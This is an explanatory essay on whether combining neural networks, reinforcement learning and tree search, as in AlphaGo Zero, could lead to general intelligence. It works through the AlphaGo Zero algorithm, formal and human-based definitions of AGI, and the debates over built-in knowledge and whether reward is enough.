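# Neural networks combined with reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence, after AlphaGo Zero

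## The ideas and the claim to be tested

In October 2017, the company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a computer program that plays the board game Go. Without training on any human games, it became stronger than any human player and any earlier Go program. It combined a neural network with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely) and search (trying out possible continuations before choosing a move). Many researchers took its success as a sign that the same combination, on richer tasks than Go, could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of ability that people have. There is now a good deal of evidence on whether it can, but the question is easy to muddle because people often mean different things by "general intelligence" and "the same combination".

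### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In noughts and crosses, for example, the network's input could be the board written as nine numbers, with 1 for a cross, −1 for a nought and 0 for an empty square. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and compresses the sum into a fixed range. Each layer of units passes its outputs to the next. A network with random weights produces random moves, and training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to some target.

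The designer chooses what the output represents. Nine probabilities, one per square, can form a policy, which is the part of a system that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. A single number can serve as the value, an estimate of how much reward will follow from the situation. Two crosses in a line with the third square open strongly affect the outcome, so training tends to produce units in the middle layers that respond to such patterns, although nobody programmed the notion of a threat. Researchers call the internal description these layers compute a learned representation. It replaces features that people would otherwise design by hand.

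One way to train the network is to give it a few thousand positions, each labelled with the move a good player chose, and adjust the weights so that this move gets a higher probability. The method is dependable because every position comes with an answer, but the network relies on the judgment of the players it learns from. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, pointed out that even the best players' judgment can be wrong, since over some twenty years backgammon experts had come to reject beliefs that nearly all of them once held.

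Reinforcement learning does without the answers. The program plays, and at the end it receives a reward, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One complete attempt of this kind, from start to final reward, is a rollout. The reward at the end carries little information about which move deserved it, and a standard remedy is to pull each value estimate toward the estimate that comes after it:

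$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $s$ is a position, $s'$ is the position at the same player's next turn, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. When the game is over, the actual reward replaces $V(s')$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, that all estimates start at 0, and that crosses complete a line from some position. The estimate for that position rises to 0.1 after the first such win, to 0.19 after the second, and closer to 1 with each further win. The estimates for positions that lead to it then begin to rise as well, so information about the result gradually spreads to earlier positions. The policy shifts toward moves with high values, but the program occasionally plays a random move so that it does not settle early on mediocre ones.

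The program also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get better as it does. In some later systems, these copies supply tasks instead of opponents. In noughts and crosses the program soon stops improving, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw, but Go leaves far more room for improvement.

With language models, reinforcement learning can start from a base model's policy instead of from random moves. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict human-made text and has not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. People have written plenty about noughts and crosses, so a base model will probably suggest the centre square without ever having played. Reinforcement learning still needs something to supply the reward. For some tasks this is a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether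 an answer, proof or piece of code is correct. The verifier for noughts and crosses is a few lines of code that look for three in a row, but nobody has written a verifier for some other tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence.

### What each ingredient lacks without the others

Search alone is enough for noughts and crosses, because the grid can be filled in at most 362,880 orders and a computer can go through them all. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In the retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10<sup>170</sup>. A program searching Go therefore has to stop long before the end of the game and judge the position it has reached. This judgement is called a value estimate, and the program needs some way to make it. Without learning, the program also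 has to start its search afresh at every move.

Without a learned representation, reinforcement learning fills in a table with one entry per position. That works for a grid with fewer than 20,000 possible arrangements. Backgammon has more than 10<sup>20</sup> positions, so after the opening a program would almost never see the same one twice, and a table is no help with a position it does not contain. A network can offer some help with new positions because it represents similar positions in similar ways.

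A network that learns its representation only from human examples has a different weakness. It predicts what people would play, and nothing in its training distinguishes strong moves from common ones.

Tesauro's backgammon programs come close to a controlled comparison of these ingredients. The earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games, had hand-made features among its inputs, and reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned by self-play, starting from random weights. With only the raw board as input and 40 hidden units, it played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games, and Tesauro found patterns in its weights that corresponded to features an expert might have designed. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, TD-Gammon became far stronger than Neurogammon. With the same features, then, learning from reward worked better than learning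 from expert examples, although human knowledge still helped a good deal.

The evidence for search is less clear. Version 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.0, which added a shallow search, lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to a former world champion by one point. But version 2.0 had also trained for much longer, so these results do not separate the effect of search from that of extra training. A few dozen games are also a small sample when dice affect the outcome.

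Arthur Samuel's draughts program was already improving through self-play in the 1950s. After TD-Gammon the approach spread slowly, partly because the best results still depended on features that people designed for each problem. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, removed much of that dependence. It learned 49 Atari video games from screen images and the score, using the same design for every game, and on 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. The researchers reset the weights before each game, so each trained network was a specialist in one game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards come only after long sequences of correct actions, DQN did about as well as random play. The first AlphaGo restored search, which DQN lacked. It learned plausible moves from human games, improved through self-play, and used the resulting policy and value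 to guide its search. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and then, in March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The later AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best-known formal definition. In words, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and its score is

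$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $\mu$ is one environment in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter wanted the weights to reward agents that, on average, prefer the simpler of the explanations that fit the same observations.

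The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excelled in only one environment, which carries a small weight, and did nothing useful in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation ranks above it. A trained AlphaGo Zero network also scores low, since it plays only Go. The training method has to be judged separately because people can apply it to other games, and much of the disagreement about AlphaGo Zero comes from treating the trained network and the method as one thing.

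AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment by simplicity and past experience, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$, so a practical test could only sample some environments. Legg and Hutter left open how well people would do, given how much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

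The other approach starts from people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education take the same tests of each faculty under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, but one with a marked weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some tasks that most people manage.

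Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a similar approach but combine the results into a single score. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and give ten abilities equal weight. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. The scores are dated, but any claim about generality has to account for the unevenness they show. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, whereas Burnell and colleagues count movement among a system's outputs, so success or failure with robots matters for Burnell's definition but hardly for Hendrycks's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult standard also leaves open whether good performance under prompting is enough.

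Both human-based definitions separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A scale that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 makes this distinction explicit. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the scale's definitions of performance as the depth of a system's abilities and generality as their breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo's place on the scale as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "Virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

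A system can meet one of the two definitions, formal or human-based, without meeting the other. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not general intelligences. It describes an imagined test in which a company's new AI system fails both tasks it is given. The company replies that the system is human-level, and that most people cannot do those tasks either. In practice, systems can be measured only against the human-based definition, so results from actual systems are mostly relevant to that one. Legg and Hutter's formal definition matters more for theory, but it describes every goal as a reward, which makes reinforcement learning look like the natural route to intelligence from the outset.

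### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of the claim is that experience alone is enough. A learner that starts with random weights and no human examples would eventually develop general ability if it were rewarded in a rich enough environment, just as AlphaGo Zero became strong at Go. This depends mainly on whether anyone can supply such an environment, and whether a learner that starts by acting randomly would ever come across the rewards in it.

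A more cautious version of the claim starts from human data and holds that a base model plus reinforcement learning and search is enough for general intelligence. On this view, text provides a broad representation and a passable first policy, and reward then pushes performance past the human examples. This version depends on two assumptions that experiments can test. The first is that reinforcement learning adds ability, rather than only making more reliable what the base model could already do occasionally. The second is that the gains spread from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one.

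The third version is that the combination is necessary but needs further ideas, such as a learned model of the physical world or a way to keep learning after training ends. Hassabis takes a similar view when he writes that AlphaGo's search and planning are critical for AGI but that true invention "will require something more". A defender can explain away any failure by pointing to a missing idea, so the claim that more is needed has content only when the defender names that idea. The claim that the combination is necessary can still be tested, because one general system built without reinforcement learning or without search would refute it.

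"Enough" needs to be defined more precisely in the first two versions. AIXI, in outline, combines only learning from experience and exhaustive lookahead, and no agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's scale. There would be little to dispute if computation were unlimited, so the question is what the combination can do with the computing power, data and time that people can provide.

### What each kind of evidence can show

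A single case like AlphaGo Zero can prove that something is possible, but not which of its circumstances mattered. Go had an exact simulator, an exact automatic reward, an opponent of matched strength and unlimited trials that were easy to run, all at once. Researchers can remove these conditions one at a time in other games and see whether the method still works, although any game still has clear rules and a result because people designed it that way. Theoretical arguments show what would follow from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in the world.

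The best way to answer questions of cause is a controlled experiment that trains one copy of a base model with reinforcement learning, leaves another copy alone, and compares the two. The result holds for the models, tasks and length of training in the experiment, and may change with more models, more tasks or longer training. Scaling measurements partly address this limit by tracing how performance grows with computing power. Extending the curve beyond the measurements requires assuming that it keeps its shape and that the score measures an ability worth having.

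A higher test score may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out questions, because a system trained on the answers may only be reproducing them. They also warn that repeated runs on the same task can give very different results. They favour testing whole systems, including tools, but acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it.

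Recall is mostly not a concern with new results in mathematics, because a proof that nobody had found cannot have been in the training data, and a proof checker can settle whether it is correct. But because the checker is a near-perfect verifier, mathematics is a poor guide to fields that lack one. Observations of agents working in software and virtual worlds cover messier tasks but are less controlled, so when an agent succeeds, it is often hard to tell which part of its training or tools was responsible. Trials on physical robots test the method where attempts are slow and expensive and no simulator is exact. These trials are usually few, and a failed grasp may be due to the gripper rather than the method.

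## AlphaGo Zero as a single case

The first AlphaGo used separate networks for policy and value, and its training began with 30 million positions from human expert games (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). AlphaGo Zero used one network for both, which started with random weights. The description below follows *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

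### One network and a search

The network's input is a stack of seventeen 19 × 19 grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven previous steps, eight mark the opponent's, and the last one gives the colour to play. The history matters because Go forbids repeated positions, so the stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. The output is a pair:

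$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The policy $p$ consists of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value $v$ runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. $P$ is the probability that the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has gone through it, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions found beyond it. One pass down the tree is called a simulation, and in self-play the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move.

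A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N_b}}{1+N}$$

The sum covers all the moves available in that position, and $c$ is a constant. $Q$ is high for moves that have turned out well. $U$ is higher for moves with a high probability, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, uses the network's policy as $P$ for the moves from it, and sets their $N$ and $Q$ to zero. It then includes $v$ in the average $Q$ of every move on the path back to the start, reversing the sign at the opponent's moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played a fast game to the end from such positions, but AlphaGo Zero uses only $v$.

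Suppose that a position has three legal moves, that $c$ is 1, and that the search has made 14 visits so far. The square root of 14 is about 3.74, which gives these scores:

| Move | $P$ | $Q$ | $N$ | $U$ | $Q+U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The next simulation therefore tries B. If it reaches a position worth −0.4, B's average over five visits falls to (4 × 0.2 − 0.4) / 5 = 0.08. The scores are now about 0.31 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.39 for C, so the search tries C next, although the network gave it only a 10% chance and no earlier simulation had visited it.

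After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the play varies. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game it is 1, so a move with 40% of the visits has a 40% chance of being played. After that it is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into $P$ at the start of each search, so that even moves with a tiny probability can get a visit.

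### Why the network copies the search

When a game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Each position, with its search probabilities and its result, becomes a training example. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's policy toward the search probabilities. The third, scaled by its own small constant $c'$, keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

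Copying the search makes sense only if the search plays better than the network alone. It usually does, because it examines what follows each move before evaluating it. Suppose that in the example above the averages settle at 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Each visit lowers a move's $U$, and the next visit goes to the move with the highest score, so the scores approach one another. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also shows this tendency in a plot. After 1,600 simulations, the scores balance when B has about 85% of the visits, A 14% and C 1%. The network had given B only 30%. If the network learned to match the new proportions exactly, the second term of the loss for this position would fall from about 1.12 to 0.46. The next search from a similar position would then start with B as the favourite and could spend its simulations on what comes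 after B.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, put this on a firmer footing. They proved that the visit proportions approximately track the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \left[\sum_a Q_a\, y_a - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, y)\right]$$

The policy $\bar\pi$ maximizes expected value minus a penalty for differing from the network's policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Its weight, $\lambda_N$, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so $\bar\pi$ depends mostly on the search results after a long search and mostly on the network after a short one. With 16 simulations instead of 1,600, move A in the example would still have slightly more visits than B.

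A short search can even make the policy worse. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give a counterexample for a search that examines only the moves the network rates most probable. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from this policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations considers only the first two moves, so it picks a move worth 0. Danihelka and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's style of search works well when there are many simulations relative to the number of moves, as there were in 2017. Even then, the improvement depends on reasonably accurate values. The result $z$ matters because it ties the values to the outcomes of finished games, whereas a network trained only on its own estimates could settle into a consistent set of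 errors.

The cycle then repeats. In the three-day run described below, the best network so far played 25,000 games in each iteration while other machines trained a new network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%. This is a form of policy iteration, an old method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. The new element was using a tree search to improve the policy and a deep network to store the result.

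Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently arrived at the same idea. They tested it on 9 × 9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and their results help to separate the effects of the network, the search and learning from search. A tree search guided by a trained policy network won 97% of games against the same search without the network. The network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the length of the plain search won only 56%. Starting from the same network, learning from search also produced stronger policies than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method without lookahead, and did so faster and more steadily over five runs. AlphaGo Zero's training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as theirs, so the basic idea works with far less computation,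 at least on a small board.

### The two training runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

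The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Three hours into the three-day run, the program grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence and could judge which groups of stones would survive. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later replaced some of them with previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the board. Human players learn these early, so the program's route to expert play was not simply a faster version of theirs.

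### Which parts of the design mattered

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from the KGS server. On a set of professional games, this network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught player was beating the network trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

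This comparison leaves out a third option: starting from human games and then improving through self-play. AlphaGo Master did that, using the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. However, Master had hand-made input features and played fast games to the end during its search. Because the programs differed in several ways, AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master does not show that the human games held Master back, or that human data generally limits how strong a program can become.

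Silver and colleagues also tested the effect of the network's design by training four networks on the same two million self-play games and pairing each with the same search. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with a residual network added more than 600 points. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600 points. A merged network takes less computation to run, but Silver and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the shared representation, which has to serve both purposes.

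Both effects are large, and neither comes from training without human games. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points. Gains from separate experiments do not simply add up, but better network design probably accounts for much of that lead.

The final tournament, at five seconds a move, also included the 40-day network without any search:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
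| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was rated 3,055, nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors. Search added another 2,130 points. Without search at decision time, AlphaGo Zero would have been well below the version that beat Lee Sedol. The network's rating doesn't show what a network could learn without search, because this one had spent 40 days learning to copy search results. The closest test of that is the Hex experiment, in which the learner without search did worse.

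### The four conditions that Go supplied

The four conditions listed earlier each enter AlphaGo Zero's algorithm at a different point.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses an exact simulator, because the rules of Go determine which position follows from each move. Exactness matters because each simulation covers many moves, so errors would accumulate. If a model predicted each next position correctly 99% of the time, it would get a line of 20 moves right only about 82% of the time. Go also has no hidden information and no chance, so the search always starts from the true position.

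A program computes AlphaGo Zero's reward, the game result $z$, by counting the final score, and winning is exactly what the designers wanted. But the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, so Silver and colleagues trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position. They also ended every game after at most 722 moves. If the reward only approximated what people want, the same cycle of search and copying would strengthen any moves that exploited the difference.

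AlphaGo Zero trained by playing itself, so its opponent always matched it in strength. A beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little from the results, because good and bad moves all lead to a loss. A program that plays itself wins half its games at every stage, even when it is moving at random. In Go, the second player usually receives 7.5 points in compensation, and the half point rules out draws, so every game has a winner. DQN had no such help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play almost never reached a reward. Many practical problems have no opponent at all. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* describes a substitute that bases the reward on whether an attempt beats the program's own past performance, but notes that this comparison gives the program little information about how to improve.

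AlphaGo Zero could generate training games far faster than people can play them. Its three-day run produced about 19 games a second, and someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Although each game took little computation, so many games required a lot in total. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts the main Go run of AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, at about 41 TPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, also learned from random play and became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. It still needed 4.2 million games, which is easy in a simulator but infeasible for most tasks in the physical world.

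### How much knowledge was built in

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), a psychologist who has long argued that minds need a good deal of innate structure, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. In his account, a true blank slate would contain little more than a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero's programmers also gave it the rules, the shape of the board and the tree search. They gave it convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every point, so the network can recognise in one corner a shape it learned in another. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess.

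Marcus contrasts AlphaGo with DQN, which had neither built-in rules nor tree search. He suspects that DQN would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo owed part of its success to the extra structure. He presents no test of this inference, though it is hard to doubt given the 2,130 points that search added. His larger point is that people can quickly learn the rules of a new game or play on a board of a different size, whereas each version of the program was tied to one game and one board.

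Hardly anyone disputes the list. Silver and colleagues published much the same list, describing it as the knowledge someone would have to replace to apply the method to a different game. They used *tabula rasa* to mean random weights and no human examples, and the description is accurate in that sense.

The better reply is that most of the built-in structure is not specific to Go. Convolutional and residual networks came from image recognition. Anthony and colleagues call MCTS a general-purpose search algorithm and note that leading programs use it in general game playing competitions. A method can have built-in parts and still be general if those parts are useful elsewhere. This weakens the inference that a method with built-in structure must be narrow, but it doesn't refute Marcus's point about the blank slate, because he counts general machinery as innate too.

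Later programs have also managed without some items on the list. Danihelka and colleagues write that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, "essentially" learns the rules from its interactions with the game. KataGo uses a single network to play on boards from 9 to 19 points wide and under several sets of rules. However, it had to train on these variations, so it does not match a person who adapts to a new board without practice.

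Wu also measured how much knowledge of Go helps training. KataGo's inputs include some hand-made features, such as whether a ladder will capture a group of stones. Without these features and two minor shortcuts for finishing games, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. Training the network to predict the score and the final owner of each point, in addition to the winner, helped slightly more, because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. The test runs lasted only two days, so they provide little evidence about final strength. Still, they suggest that human knowledge of Go speeds up learning a good deal but isn't essential. Wu did not test removing tree search or convolution, the structure that Marcus considers most important.

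Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, took the opposite position in a debate with Marcus in October 2017. Marcus listed ten things that an intelligent machine might need from the start, including representations of objects and of cause and effect, and reports that LeCun thought none of them had to be innate. AlphaGo Zero cannot settle this disagreement, because Go requires hardly anything on the list. It does show that the designers' choices mattered. They knew that looking ahead helps in Go, and they had exact rules for the search to use. Where nobody can write down the rules, a program has to learn its own model before it can use tree search.

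### What one success can establish

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without human examples. Before 2017 it was reasonable to think such examples were necessary, since every program at that level had used them. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the result, because both runs succeeded and other groups have since reached similar strength starting from random play.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems" such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the result as evidence that AI abilities can grow very quickly and that general algorithms matter a great deal. The evidence for rapid growth is striking, at least for Go,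 since 36 hours of self-play were enough to overtake a program that had taken months to train. The evidence about generality is much weaker, because one strong program with a simple design is weak evidence of how simple a program with broad abilities could be.

Silver and colleagues were more careful in their technical notes, writing that the approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see everything. Marcus likewise expected the method to carry over to games of this kind and to work less well on tasks that differed more from them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still limits its claim of superhuman learning and reasoning to "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games".

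Someone who believed the method would work almost anywhere would have predicted success at Go, and so would someone who believed it works only where all four conditions hold. The result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one view to the other.

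## Arguments from theory, and who holds them

Since AlphaGo Zero's success fits both views, people who expect the method to generalise have needed other arguments. The best-known come from David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning. They concern the limits of human data, the abilities that reward can produce, and the kinds of method that have done best in the past. Fairly simple mathematics also limits what we can expect self-play and win-or-lose rewards to do.

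### The ceiling on human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter circulated as a preprint in 2025, Silver and Sutton predict that agents learning mainly from their own experience will overtake systems that learn mainly from people. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but point out that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from what people already know. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, so an agent that only imitates them would not get beyond what its teachers knew.

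But a model may be able to make discoveries that are missing from its data. Every theorem follows from axioms and rules in textbooks, so a model that has learned the individual steps may combine them in an order nobody has tried. Pooling many people's judgment also helps. Suppose a position has two plausible moves, and each player picks the better one 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three players would be right about 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 players about 98%. A network that learned from all of them and always played the most popular move would beat each of them.

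Pooling does not correct mistakes that everyone shares, such as the beliefs that backgammon experts eventually had to give up. The ceiling is therefore real for shared errors and for facts that only an experiment can reveal, but much less certain for conclusions that follow from what people already know. Silver and Sutton's examples support their claim that imitation "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, but not their stronger claim that human-centred training leaves agents unable to go beyond existing knowledge at all.

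They add that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. They cite no measurements for this. If they are right, something else has to drive progress, but it doesn't follow that learning from experience can.

Silver and Sutton choose experience as training data because it improves along with the agent. A stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never sees, whereas any fixed method of generating artificial data eventually becomes too easy. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. In Go, an improving opponent supplied the harder situations, but other tasks may run out of them, as noughts and crosses does, or supply them too slowly. Silver and Sutton mention this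 slowness as a safety benefit, since the time taken by work such as drug trials may slow AI that improves itself. It would also slow the learning they hope for.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning agents mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft but never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. In their account, language models gained breadth from human text but in exchange lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They think agents can now have both, because agents can operate ordinary computer interfaces and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning.

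### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that almost any simple goal would be enough for an agent to develop intelligence. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward in some environment. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. These abilities don't need separate rewards. Similarly, Go researchers used to study openings, shape and endgames as separate problems, and AlphaZero learned all of them from the reward for winning. As an extreme example, they imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might come to study the tides, persuade people to help, and build a company.

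Combining neural networks with reinforcement learning can lead to general intelligence only if a single reward number can express the goal, the environment makes broad ability useful, and the learner can find the behaviour that brings the most reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, attack the single number. The usual way to combine several objectives is to add them up with weights, and they point out that some good compromises can never win under any weighting. Suppose that a delivery robot can choose among three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one scores 0 and 10, and one scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores

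$$\max\{10w,\; 10(1-w)\} \ge 5$$

No choice of $w$ selects the balanced policy, although most people would want it.

The example rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number reward. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores, given at the end of the delivery, is also a single number, and it selects the balanced policy. Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so their framework allows this. When safety and speed both vary continuously, no single number can represent a strict priority, in which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs every gain in speed. In practice, a designer can measure safety in steps and make each step worth more than the whole range of speed, so this limit matters little for real systems.

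Vamplew and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. An agent that tracks each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while one that sees only a total has no basis for adapting. They also argue from biology that, although evolution may have a single measure of success, a mammal has separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain. These drives work on different time scales, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Some brain regions seem to compare different rewards on a common scale, but the weight given to each reward keeps changing, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. Silver and colleagues would describe such drives as internal rewards that serve reproduction.

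The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and the development of language, though not for language of full human complexity. They also accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal goals, but argue mainly that designers would do better to supply these goals directly. Because an agent with several rewards still learns by reinforcement, the wider claim about reinforcement learning could hold even if they are entirely right.

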